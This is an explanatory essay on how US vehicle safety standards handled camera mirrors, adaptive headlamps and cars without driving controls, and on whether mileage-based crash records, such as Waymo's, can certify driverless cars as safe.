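In 2014 the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, a trade association, and Tesla asked NHTSA to accept cameras and screens in place of mirrors. Daimler Trucks North America asked for the same on heavy vehicles in 2015. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 111, Rear Visibility* (2019), both petitions gave better fuel economy as the main benefit, because mirrors add drag, and neither included safety data. In June 2016 the agency wrote to the Alliance and Tesla with questions about image quality and drivers' reactions, but three years later it had not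 received a complete answer.

In October 2019, NHTSA asked the public 21 questions in an advance notice, which an agency uses to gather evidence before proposing any change. Velvac, a mirror manufacturer, had already written to suggest requiring both a camera and a mirror, so that the driver would have a fallback. Velvac had an obvious interest in that requirement, but its point about a fallback is sound.

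Regulators abroad allowed cameras to replace mirrors sooner. UN Regulation 46, which most European countries use to approve mirrors and similar devices, also required mirrors until 2016. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published test procedures for camera systems in 2015, and the UN regulation adopted much of their content the next year. Japan also allowed cameras in 2016, and Toyota's Lexus brand later sold a version of its ES saloon there with screens instead of outside mirrors. By October 2019, only two such models had gone on sale anywhere, and one was a Volkswagen limited to 250 cars.

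Shortly before the 2019 notice, the US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates commercial trucks in use, granted an exemption that let truck operators use cameras instead of mirrors. NHTSA still required mirrors on new trucks, so manufacturers had to install mirrors that owners could then remove.

### Cameras against mirrors

NHTSA had reasons for caution beyond the missing data. In 2017 its researchers compared a prototype camera system on a 2016 Audi A4 with the ordinary mirrors of a 2017 model. They tested both on public roads, on test tracks and in a laboratory, by day and night and in rain. The cameras were usable in most conditions and gave a better picture than the mirrors at dawn and dusk.

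The mirrors did better in other respects. The camera system squeezed the image sideways, which made objects look narrower and harder to notice. The screen was very bright at night, even on its night setting. Bright lights spread into the dark areas around them, a fault called blooming, and in some conditions this exceeded the ISO limit. In rain, droplets on the lens hid part of the view. The screens also sat lower than mirrors, which confused drivers until they adapted. NHTSA had the car only briefly and ran a limited set of tests, and a prototype may be worse than a finished product. But truck drivers had already found their screens too bright in a study that the agency finished in 2011, and its researchers had called the problem solvable then.

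The German Federal Highway Research Institute reached a more favourable conclusion in 2015. It tested cars and trucks and found that a good enough camera system can give drivers a sufficient view after a fairly short time getting used to it. It did not establish how good the system must be to match a mirror.

Judging distance may be harder on a screen. Unlike a screen, a mirror shows each eye a slightly different reflection, which gives the driver some sense of depth, and it shows more of the next lane when the driver leans forward. The German researchers noted the difference but did not measure its effect on safety. The sense of depth from having two eyes weakens with distance, so for a car 50 metres back the size of the image probably matters more, which makes the squeezed picture in NHTSA's test the greater worry at that distance.

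Delay adds a small error of its own. UN Regulation 46 allows a lag of up to 0.2 seconds between the scene and the screen. The resulting error in position is

*d* = *v* × *t*,

where *v* is the speed at which the other car is closing and *t* is the lag. At 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the screen can show an overtaking car two metres further back than it really is.

Some people may be unable to use the screens comfortably. The head of Gentex, which makes camera mirrors, said in 2018 that roughly 5 to 10 percent of motorists got motion sickness or had trouble judging depth when watching the video. NHTSA researchers had experienced such problems in test cars, but the agency knew of no proper study of them. The placement of the screens also matters. In a 2014 road study by Ali and Bazilah, drivers with cameras instead of mirrors watched the road ahead more, but they also glanced down more at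 a low central screen and felt sick more often. Large and colleagues tested five screen layouts in a driving simulator in 2016 and found that drivers tended to prefer screens where the mirrors would have been.

Mirrors also fail in simpler ways than cameras. A cracked mirror still shows most of the view, and the driver can see the crack. A camera can go blank because of an electrical fault, and NHTSA has found condensation inside cameras on recent production cars. A mirror also works with the ignition off, so someone in a parked car can check for cyclists before opening the door. NHTSA pointed out in *Removing Regulatory Barriers for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2019) that it did not have this use in mind when it wrote the requirement.

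The standard was easy to write because requiring a mirror also guarantees many properties that nobody had to specify. A mirror shows the scene without delay, needs no power and never freezes on an old picture. The standard is slow to change because anyone who wants to allow a substitute has to list these properties, decide which ones matter and set a measurable limit for each. NHTSA's 21 questions are largely such a list, covering resolution, brightness, glare, water, ageing, warnings of malfunction and what happens when the engine is off.

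NHTSA has not finished the list. In 2025, it was seeking permission to keep collecting data on how drivers use cameras and mirrors so it could decide what to do about the 2019 notice. The United States still requires mirrors on cars with human drivers, twelve years after the first petition. It is unclear how much harm the delay has done, because the petitioners wanted to save fuel and the safety evidence is mixed. Europe and Japan could now provide crash records for cars with cameras, but few of these cars have been sold, and people who buy expensive options may drive differently from everyone else.

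### The rule that added a camera

The same standard accommodated another use of cameras much more easily. Drivers who reverse over people often cannot see them, because no mirror shows the area just behind the car. Many of the victims are small children. In 2008 Congress told NHTSA to expand the required rear view, without specifying whether mirrors, sensors, cameras or something else should provide it.

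In its proposal in the Federal Register (2010), NHTSA compared extra convex mirrors, video, object sensors, and video combined with sensors. The final rule of 2014 requires an image. Within two seconds of the driver selecting reverse, the screen must show a set of cylinders that testers place in an area about 3 metres wide and 6 metres long behind the car. All new light vehicles had to comply by May 2018. NHTSA expected the cameras to save 58 to 69 lives a year once every vehicle on the road had one.

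That rule still came three years behind Congress's timetable, mostly because of arguments over cost. But NHTSA only had to show that a camera helped, not that it was as good as a mirror in every respect, because cars still had to have mirrors. The rule also specifies what the image must show without mentioning a camera, so manufacturers could use a better way of producing the image, although the rule is written on the assumption that someone is looking at it.

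### Headlamps

Lighting rules have held back new designs for even longer. From 1940, American cars used the sealed beam, a single glass unit containing the filament, reflector and lens. State laws settled on one round type, seven inches (178 mm) across, and the federal lighting standard, FMVSS 108, kept the sealed-beam requirement in the late 1960s. Reflectors in older lamps tarnished, which dimmed the light over the years, but replacing a sealed beam also replaced the reflector and lens. Any garage could stock the right part.

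By the 1960s, European makers were using separate halogen bulbs in lamps that they could shape to suit the car. In the United States, regulators allowed more sizes of sealed beam over the years, but NHTSA did not permit replaceable bulbs until 1983, after a petition from Ford and 43 years after the sealed beam arrived. The change also had a drawback, because the plastic lenses of modern headlamps turn cloudy with age and replacing the bulb does not fix that.

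Adaptive headlights came next. They leave the main beam on and dim only the parts that would dazzle other people. Makers were selling them in Europe by the early 2010s, but FMVSS 108 set brightness limits for an upper beam and a lower beam, and a beam that changes shape fitted neither set. Toyota petitioned NHTSA in 2013. The agency proposed a change in October 2018, and in November 2021 Congress gave it two years to finish. NHTSA issued the final rule in February 2022, nearly nine years after the petition. The new American tests differed from the European ones, so makers could not just switch on the systems they already sold abroad, and American buyers waited about two more years for the first compliant cars.

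Adaptive headlights complicate the usual advice to write performance standards instead of naming devices. Brightness limits at fixed points are a performance standard, but they blocked a new design as firmly as the requirement for mirrors did, because the people who wrote them assumed a lamp would have two settings.

### How a test becomes a design rule

Driverless cars face both obstacles, and NHTSA illustrated each with one standard in its May 2019 notice. FMVSS 135, on brakes, requires a particular control outright: "The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control." FMVSS 126, on stability control, assumes a steering wheel only because its test uses a machine to turn one.

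In a 2016 letter to Google, NHTSA said it would accept certificates only for cars that it could test. This in effect made its test procedures design rules, because a maker had to meet the requirement and also build the car so that testers could carry out every step of the procedure on it. When NHTSA withdrew that position in 2020, it conceded that the letter had "imposed major design restrictions". The letter had also departed from what NHTSA had told manufacturers since at least 1974, which was that its test procedures bound only the agency itself.

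The 2020 notice removed the implicit design rule but kept the explicit ones, so a manufacturer still cannot leave out a part that the text of a standard requires, such as the brake pedal or the sun visor.

The government also still needs some way of checking the car. NHTSA listed six in 2019:

- let the automated system drive normally;
- have the car run a test programme stored in advance;
- steer and brake it from an outside device;
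- simulate the test on a computer;
- examine the maker's technical documents;
- test a similar car that has human controls.

None of these methods is as good as having a tester turn the steering wheel. A car that drives sensibly will not perform the violent swerve that the stability test requires. It can do so in a special test mode, but then someone has to show that it behaves the same way outside that mode. If NHTSA uses simulations or documents, it has to rely on the maker's account. NHTSA could test a similar car with a steering wheel and pedals, but that car differs from the one on sale in the parts at issue.

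### Interpretation

A maker whose design conflicts with a standard can argue that the standard, properly read, allows it. If the agency agrees, this is the quickest solution, and it does not limit the number of cars. The agency allowed Cadillac's screen this way.

Zoox, a subsidiary of Amazon, self-certified a taxi with no driving controls in 2022, and NHTSA opened an inquiry. In a statement to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the company said the dispute was about mirrors, windscreen wipers, a defroster and a foot-operated brake pedal, and argued that such equipment makes sense only for human drivers. That is a good reason to change the standards, but a much weaker reason to think they don't already require the equipment. Zoox agreed to seek an exemption after a standoff of about two years, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026).

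Tesla is now making a similar attempt on a larger scale. On 3 September 2026 it began carrying paying passengers in Austin, Texas, in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had certified that the car meets all applicable standards. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day, and its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at about 1,000. The agency wants to know to what extent Tesla based its certification on deciding that some standards do not apply to the Cybercab.

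A week later, NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests for information, according to Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026). NHTSA asked how a car without a pedal satisfies the foot-control requirement. It also asked whether Tesla had relied on temporary controls to certify the car and, if so, how removing them complied with the law, which forbids manufacturers from disabling required safety equipment. NHTSA has not established that Tesla did this. Tesla received an extension to 30 October. No outcome was public by early December, when Tesla was already running the Cybercab in Dallas and preparing to start in Miami.

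Tesla's position looks weak on the wording of the brake standard, but that may not matter much in practice. Axios describes the company as betting that its interpretation will hold up or that the government will change the rules before the disagreement has consequences, and the government is changing them.

### Temporary exemption

NHTSA can temporarily exempt a carmaker from part of a standard. The carmaker has to show, for instance, that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies, or that the exemption would help develop a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering safety. The limit is 2,500 vehicles a year, according to WardsAuto.

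In February 2020, NHTSA granted Nuro the first exemption for a vehicle with an automated driving system. Nuro's R2 was a small electric delivery vehicle with a top speed of 25 miles (40 km) an hour and no room for people, but the standard for low-speed vehicles still required mirrors and a windscreen. Nuro wanted to remove the mirrors, which can strike pedestrians, and replace the glass with a panel that would absorb energy if the vehicle hit someone. It also needed an exemption from part of the reversing-camera requirement, which was written for vehicles with a driver watching the screen. NHTSA exempted the R2 from all of these requirements for two years and up to 5,000 vehicles.

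In return for the exemption, NHTSA could set conditions, and it required Nuro to report on how the vehicle drove. No federal standard gives the agency that much information about driving software. An exemption can therefore strengthen the regulator even though it weakens the rule. A maker that certifies its own car under a generous reading of the standards does not have to send NHTSA such reports to sell it, although separate orders on crash reporting still apply.

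The limit on the number of exempt vehicles works while a design is new, but becomes a serious obstacle once a company wants to mass-produce it. NHTSA (2026) asked for comments in March on Zoox's request for exemption from parts of eight standards, and granted an exemption on 30 July. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports that Amazon hopes eventually to build 10,000 of the taxis a year. It gives the limit as 2,500 vehicles over two years, while Axios gives it as 2,500 a year. Either limit would prevent Zoox from using its planned factory fully.

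Waiting for a decision can also hurt a manufacturer. In 2022 General Motors asked for an exemption for the Origin, a shuttle without driving controls, and in 2024 it gave up the vehicle without having received one. CBT News reports that the company cited regulatory uncertainty as one reason. The uncertainty was probably not decisive, because the company's driverless subsidiary had other serious problems by then, including an accident in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

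Tesla's estimated 1,000 Cybercabs would be well under the annual limit for an exemption. The company is presumably avoiding an exemption because it hopes to exceed that limit later.

### Amendment

Amending a standard solves the problem for every carmaker and any number of vehicles, but it takes years. By March 2016, a government research centre had listed the standards that assume a human driver. NHTSA amended the crash-protection standards in 2022. It asked for ideas on the crash-avoidance standards in 2019 and first proposed changes to them in March 2026.

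Most of the proposals are narrow. NHTSA would no longer require a display of the selected gear in vehicles where nobody selects the gear. It would also lift the requirements for wipers and defrosters, on the grounds that they serve no safety need in a vehicle without manual controls (NHTSA, 2026). Makers must currently put the label showing tyre pressures on the "driver's side". As National Law Review explains, a car without driving controls may not have a driver's side, so under another proposal the label could go on the left.

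The June 2026 proposal to drop the manual brake control and keep the stopping distances is more substantial. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, the agency would use a different test to check those distances, and cars with manual controls would still have to meet all the existing requirements. In October the agency also proposed to let makers fit blue-green lights to show other road users that a car is driving itself, according to O'Neill (2026), *The NHTSA Wants Custom Lights To Identify Driverless Cars*.

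NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison said in a July interview that the agency wants to keep the performance requirements and "get rid of the design-restricting elements" (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). He called it common sense that a vehicle no human will ever operate should not need mirrors. He added that federal standards do not require a steering wheel, though they refer to one indirectly.

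The published proposals do not yet cover mirrors, but the government's July 2026 agenda of planned rules includes them. *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, summarizes that agenda.

| Standard | What assumes a driver | Planned change for cars without manual controls | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | Gear display | Remove the requirement | Proposed in March |
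| 103 and 104 | Defroster and wipers | Remove the requirements | Proposed in March |
| 108 | Manual control of signals | Allow automatic control and optional blue-green lights | Proposed in October |
| 110 | Label on the "driver's side" | Allow it on the left | Proposed |
| 135 | Foot brake | Remove the control, keep the stopping distances | Proposed in June |
| 111 | Mirrors and reversing camera | Require detection of the test cylinders | On the agenda |
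| 126 | Steering wheel in the stability test | Adapt the standard to cars without one | On the agenda |
| 201 and 208 | Sun visors | Revise the requirement | On the agenda |

None of these changes is final. Morrison said at a recent workshop that the agency's engineers and lawyers were working on final versions and that he expected them soon, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026). Until the changes are final, the existing standards apply, as NHTSA stressed when it opened the Tesla inquiry.

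The plan for FMVSS 111 shows what a better requirement might look like. Instead of displaying the test cylinders on a screen, the car would have to detect them, whether by camera, radar or some other means. But the cylinders cover only the area just behind a reversing car. Mirrors also help drivers change lanes safely, and detecting a stationary cylinder doesn't test that ability. Once mirrors are removed, no federal standard will cover whether the car detects a motorcycle coming up alongside. NHTSA plans to cover such abilities in separate standards for driving skill, which it has not yet proposed. Removing mirrors from driverless cars is still right, because the software cannot use them.

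### In defence of required devices

Mirrors and headlamps are evidence against requiring specific devices, but both examples were selected because the requirement went wrong, and people don't petition to remove requirements that still work. American cars have been required to have seat belts for as long as mirrors, and no invention has made seat belts obsolete.

Required devices are cheap to check. An inspector can see whether a car has a mirror and can measure its view with simple equipment. A laboratory checking a camera system against the ISO procedures has to measure resolution, brightness, delay and blooming under controlled light. The difference in cost matters to a regulator overseeing hundreds of models and to a small manufacturer paying for its own tests.

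Mandates also spread a proven device quickly to all buyers. Stability control reached nearly every new light vehicle under a mandate, and reversing cameras did so within about four years of the final rule. Carmakers were already fitting both, so the rules only partly explain their spread. Mandates make the most difference for buyers of cheaper cars, because carmakers tend to put new equipment in expensive models first.

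A simple device is also hard to game. A mirror cannot detect a test and change how it works, as Volkswagen's emissions software did. This advantage shrinks when the device contains software, because the device may be installed but work badly. The advantage also depends on the inspector seeing the car that customers use, which is why NHTSA's question to Tesla about temporary controls matters.

Mandating a device is most reasonable when it has already proved itself, when its presence nearly guarantees the result, and when nothing better seems likely soon. Mirrors met those conditions in 1968, and so did the sealed beam in 1940. The regulators' mistake came later, when the conditions had changed and no procedure required anyone to review the mandates. A mandate could include a date by which the agency must review it, and could allow any other device that a maker shows to be at least as good.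 The American rules on exemptions already contain a test of equal safety, but they limit its use to 2,500 vehicles a year. Lifting that limit for devices with a good record would let the standard keep up with technology. The maker would have to supply the evidence, which the Alliance and Tesla did not do in their 2014 petition.

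## Can a record of results in use certify that a system is safe?

A certificate could be based on the harm a system has done in use rather than on its equipment. The public mostly cares about that harm, and few passengers mind whether a taxi uses cameras or radar. Makers would be free to choose how to prevent harm, so such a rule would not have blocked camera mirrors or adaptive headlights. A record also covers rain, low sun, cyclists and anything else the cars have met, including situations that nobody thought to put in a staged test.

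Serious harm is rare per mile. Human drivers in the United States cover roughly 100 million miles for each death, so a fleet has to drive a very long way before the absence of deaths is good evidence that it is safe.

### How many miles are enough

Suppose that a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death. If its true death rate is *R* per mile and deaths occur independently of each other, the chance of such a clean record is e^(−*Rn*). To claim with confidence *C* that the true rate is below *R*, the fleet must drive far enough to bring that chance down to 1 − *C*. Solving for the distance gives

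*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) ÷ *R*.

At 95 percent confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the fleet needs to drive, without a death, about three times the average distance between deaths for human drivers. A fleet no safer than human drivers would do this only one time in twenty.

The American death rate was 1.02 per 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, so *n* is about 294 million miles. The rate for all of 2025 was 1.10, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026), which gives 272 million. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the American research organisation RAND, made this calculation well known. It used the 2013 rate of 1.09 and arrived at 275 million miles,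 which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

The formula has proved more reliable than the timetable. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs most of America's driverless taxis, had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Six months later Waymo put the total at 271.3 million. A large operator can now cover Kalra and Paddock's distance in less than a year and a half, but only by carrying the public during that time.

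If one death occurs, the distance required for the same confidence rises to 4.74 ÷ *R*, or 465 million miles at the 2026 rate, and a second death raises it to 617 million miles.

A clean record of 294 million miles would also establish only that the fleet is no worse than human drivers. Showing that it is better by some fraction *A* takes much longer. For 95 percent confidence, and an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, Kalra and Paddock's formula can be written as

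*n* = (1 − *A*) × (1.645 + 0.842)² ÷ (*A*² × *R*).

Because *A* is squared in the denominator, halving the improvement roughly quadruples the distance needed to demonstrate it. Demonstrating a 20 percent improvement required 11 billion miles at the 2013 death rate and requires about 12 billion at the 2026 rate. For a 5 percent improvement, Kalra and Paddock calculated 215 billion miles.

This second formula relies on a bell curve, which Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, criticises as inaccurate when crashes are few. The error is small for a 20 percent improvement, because the fleet would have around 100 deaths by the time it had driven the required miles, but it is serious for a large improvement. For a fleet with 80 percent fewer deaths than human drivers, the formula gives about 190 million miles, which is less than a fleet with no deaths needs. An exact calculation gives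 about 620 million miles, with no more than two deaths.

Less severe outcomes are much more frequent, so assessing their rates takes far fewer miles. The table applies the same two formulas to the national death rate and to the human crash rates that Waymo uses for the areas where it operates.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles with no event, to show the rate is no worse | Miles to show a 20 percent improvement |
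|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.02 | 294 million | 12 billion |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 21 | 14 million | 590 million |
| Crash with an airbag deployment | 161 | 1.9 million | 77 million |
| Crash with any injury | 377 | 0.8 million | 33 million |

Counting injuries therefore makes a track record practical. To estimate deaths from it, a certifier also needs to know the ratio of minor to fatal crashes. Researchers know that ratio reasonably well for human drivers, but it could differ for software, which could have few minor crashes and still occasionally fail to brake at all.

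### Waymo's record

Waymo compares its cars' crashes with those of all human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same areas and on the same kinds of road, excluding freeways. It takes the data on human crashes from police reports and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. Any crash in which something touches a moving Waymo car counts, whoever was at fault.

The published reductions imply the crash counts below. The intervals come from exact Poisson limits on those counts and treat the human rate as known.

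| Outcome, to June 2026 | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

Chance alone can't plausibly explain differences this large. But the intervals reflect only chance, and the larger uncertainties come from how Waymo matched the two groups.

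Many people never report a crash to the police, whereas companies must report theirs to NHTSA. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that deploy airbags or cause serious injuries, so those comparisons probably understate its advantage. But it doesn't count a crash as serious until it has the police report. With only three crashes in that category, two more would lower the reduction from 95 to 91 percent.

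Driverless cars also injure fewer people partly because they are often empty, as when a taxi is on its way to its next customer. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined federal crash reports from all the driverless operators and found that about half of the cars had no passenger. Above a severity threshold, 28 percent of driverless crashes injured somebody, compared with 66 percent of crashes involving human drivers. Among driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44 percent, so empty seats account for about 42 percent of the gap. Empty seats do reduce injuries, but they are not evidence of good driving. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes. That is a good answer, and it makes the airbag figure the better measure of how well the software drives.

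The most useful outside check is IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers reviewed 736 crashes of automated cars on public roads between 2021 and 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22 percent of them to the police. Of those, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars. Over about 50 million miles, the Waymo cars had 68 percent fewer such crashes than human drivers in the same places, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes.

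IIHS found 76 percent fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 percent more in Austin, where there were few crashes to count. Waymo reports its biggest drop in injury crashes, 90 percent, in San Francisco. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they counted different outcomes over different periods. But a buyer would learn very little from a certificate that quoted one of these percentages without the method behind it.

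Much of the variation between cities in Waymo's own results comes from differences in the human crash rates used for comparison. Waymo's cars have similar injury-crash rates in Phoenix and San Francisco, 0.56 and 0.67 per million miles, while the human rates are 1.95 and 6.71.

Nobody yet knows whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. The company says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant answer, and it publishes no separate figure for deaths. Its total mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a group of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo's software could not have prevented the crash, but a count of fatal crashes regardless of fault must include it.

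The national death rate is also an imperfect benchmark for a single fleet. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has been in one crash in 100 miles. Dividing all deaths by all miles therefore favours human drivers in a comparison with a fleet whose record includes every crash it was involved in. A matched human rate would be higher, so a fleet would need somewhat fewer miles to show that its own rate is lower.

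Other companies provide even less data. American operators must report crashes to NHTSA but not the miles they drive, and among the operators IIHS studied, only Waymo published its driverless mileage. IIHS therefore could not calculate a crash rate for Zoox or Cruise, and it concluded that the federal system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. A regulator that wants to certify results has to require operators to report mileage, broken down by place and by whether a human was supervising, which would be easy to do.

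### Better than a human driver

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry proposed that authorities should license automated driving only if it is expected to cause less harm than human driving. Engineers call this a positive risk balance, and the German car industry adopted it as its main criterion. Waymo's comparison tests for this balance.

In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), Philip Koopman, a safety engineer, and William Widen, a law professor, accept the criterion as necessary but argue that it is far from sufficient. They first point out that the human driver is hard to define. The average includes drunk drivers, country roads at dusk, snow, and cars about 12 years old. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile varies about fivefold by road type alone. A new automated car on quiet city streets in good weather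 could therefore beat the average without driving well.

They also describe a "risk subsidy". For example, automated cars could have 10 percent fewer deaths than the general fleet only because they have automatic emergency braking. Switching on the automated driver could make each car more dangerous than leaving a human to drive it, but the braking would more than make up for the difference. A comparison with the general fleet would then make the automated driver appear safer than a human.

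The choice of baseline matters less for Waymo than it would for a fleet with a small advantage. Swiss Re, a reinsurer working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers overall. Compared with drivers of recent models, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. No comparable figures exist for sober and attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. If such drivers had only half as many injury crashes as the average, Waymo's reduction would still be about 64 percent, but a company that was only 15 percent better than average would have more injury crashes than those drivers.

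Koopman and Widen also object that total deaths don't show who gets hurt. Deaths could fall by half while every remaining victim was a child getting on or off a school bus. They cite the transport researcher Noah Goodall, who doubted that people would accept a car that killed 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians, even though it would save 900 lives overall. An expert group advising the European Commission similarly recommended in 2020 that no category of road user should face more risk than before.

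A certifier can check whether a system has made some groups less safe by breaking the record down by group, provided that the groups are large enough. Waymo reports 93 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have had, 86 percent fewer with cyclists and 82 percent fewer with motorcyclists, so on its figures none of these groups has been made less safe. Smaller groups are harder to judge. The pedestrian figure rests on seven crashes, where human drivers would have had 93, and dividing those seven among children, wheelchair users and road workers would leave too few to compare.

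Averages can also hide driving that a court would call negligent. Koopman and Widen point out that if a driver runs a red light and kills somebody, the law doesn't excuse it because the driver's record is otherwise excellent, and they see no reason to excuse a computer. They want automated cars to have both fewer at-fault crashes and fewer total crashes than ordinary drivers. The requirement for fewer total crashes prevents a company from dismissing every collision as the other driver's mistake. For example, a robotaxi that often brakes for no visible reason may be hit from behind twice as often as other cars without ever being at fault.

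The available data allow a rough check of that example. Waymo had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes where human drivers would have had 169. Jang found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times they were hit from behind, whereas for human drivers the two were equally common. If Jang's ratio also holds for Waymo's injury crashes, Waymo's cars were hit from behind about 79 times and human drivers would have been hit about 85 times. Other drivers would then be running into Waymo's cars almost as often as into human-driven ones, which doesn't suggest a serious problem with sudden braking. Nearly all of the reduction in front-to-rear injury crashes would come from Waymo's cars very rarely hitting the vehicle ahead.

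Some bad driving never enters a crash record. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded about 20 occasions on which Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses, and Waymo recalled its software that December. None of those cars hit a child, so the violations did not affect the injury statistics. NHTSA acted on them without waiting for a casualty, which a certifier that looked only at injuries could not have done.

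*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) collects other harms of this kind. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work, for example by stopping in front of fire engines. A car that stops when its software cannot handle a situation lowers its own risk of a crash but may delay an ambulance. If someone then dies in hospital, no crash database will link the death to the car. Nobody had definitively shown that any of the San Francisco incidents harmed a person, but they may have been harmless or the harm may just have been hard to trace.

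The average still matters, but these objections are reasons to publish it with the separate results it combines, and to treat some kinds of driving as unacceptable whatever the average is.

### The cost of waiting

Demanding more evidence can also lead to deaths. About 36,600 people died on American roads in 2025, and if automated cars are safer, some people will die in crashes the cars would have avoided while the evidence is gathered. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, also at RAND, modelled this in 2017 and found that releasing automated cars when they are 10 percent safer than human drivers would usually save more lives over the following decades than waiting until they are nearly perfect. In their model, releasing the cars early also makes them improve faster, because they learn from driving.

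The argument is strong against anyone who demands perfection, but it is less helpful to a certifier, who has to find out whether a car has reached the 10 percent improvement. Establishing an improvement that small in the death rate takes about 55 billion miles of driving by Kalra and Paddock's formula. A company whose car met the threshold could not prove it until long after a general release. If the car were instead 10 percent worse, nobody could prove that until long after release either.

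The number of lives at stake in a delay also depends on the size of the fleet. In early 2026 Waymo's cars were driving about 200 million miles a year, a distance over which average human drivers would cause roughly two deaths. Holding a fleet at that size for a few months to study a problem would therefore directly lead to few additional deaths. More lives are at stake if the pause pushes back the date at which such cars do a substantial share of the country's driving. Koopman and Widen add that haste also does harm. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, well before a death would have been expected at the rate for human drivers.

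Waymo's fleet has had 80 percent fewer injury crashes over hundreds of millions of miles, which makes a good case for letting it keep operating even though its death rate is uncertain. A newcomer without a record cannot rely on this evidence, because it concerns Waymo's cars and not driverless cars in general.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

Crashes are sudden and visible, which makes it much easier to judge driving safety by results. New Zealand's building code shows what can happen when harm takes years to appear.

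The Building Act of 1991 replaced a patchwork of detailed local rules with a national code that set goals for buildings. Walls had to keep out water that could cause undue dampness or damage, and the structural frame had to last at least 50 years. Builders could follow a published solution that officials had accepted, or propose an alternative and persuade the local council or a private certifier that it would meet the goals. The reformers hoped for cheaper and more inventive buildings.

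They got new designs quickly. In the 1990s many builders put up Mediterranean-style houses with flat roofs, narrow eaves or none, and a smooth skin of plaster over fibre-cement or polystyrene sheets. They often fixed the skin directly to the frame, with no gap for water to drain. A mid-1990s change to the timber standard also let them build frames from pine without preservative. Water got in through small cracks and badly sealed windows, could not get out, and rotted the wood behind walls that still looked sound.

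The failure was plainly systemic by 2002, when an official inquiry led by Don Hunn reported. PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated in 2009 that it affected about 42,000 homes, with a plausible range of 22,000 to 89,000, and would cost around NZ$11 billion. Many of the building companies had closed by then. Owners sued the councils that had approved the work, so ratepayers paid much of the cost.

The goals of a dry wall and a frame that lasts 50 years were sensible. But an inspector could not watch a new house for 50 years, and nobody had a dependable test to predict how an unfamiliar type of wall would perform over that time. In practice, the inspector judged whether the plans looked reasonable. Older houses had a long record of staying dry, but that record came from designs with wide eaves and treated timber, and builders had since changed both.

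Performance goals were not the only cause. Poor workmanship also contributed, and the untreated timber was allowed by a change to a detailed technical standard, which a traditional code would also contain. Peter May, a political scientist who studied the episode in 2003, emphasised accountability, because the new system gave builders and certifiers more discretion without holding them properly accountable for how they used it. The government's reforms are consistent with this view. It kept the goals, but the Building Act of 2004 introduced licensing for builders and closer supervision of the councils that approve their work. New official solutions specified treated framing, and a drained cavity behind the riskier types of wall.

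If a code for automated driving required only "fewer injuries than human drivers", a regulator could begin to check compliance within months, which is an advantage over New Zealand's building code. On the day of a first release, though, the certifier would have no results to check, just as the building inspector had none.

### First releases and rare disasters

A track record exists only after people have been exposed to the risk, so it can't justify a system's first release. Companies test self-driving cars on the road before release with a safety driver at the wheel, but the crash record from those tests reflects how the driver and the car performed together. Engineers can reconstruct what the car would have done if the driver had not stepped in, but that evidence comes partly from simulation.

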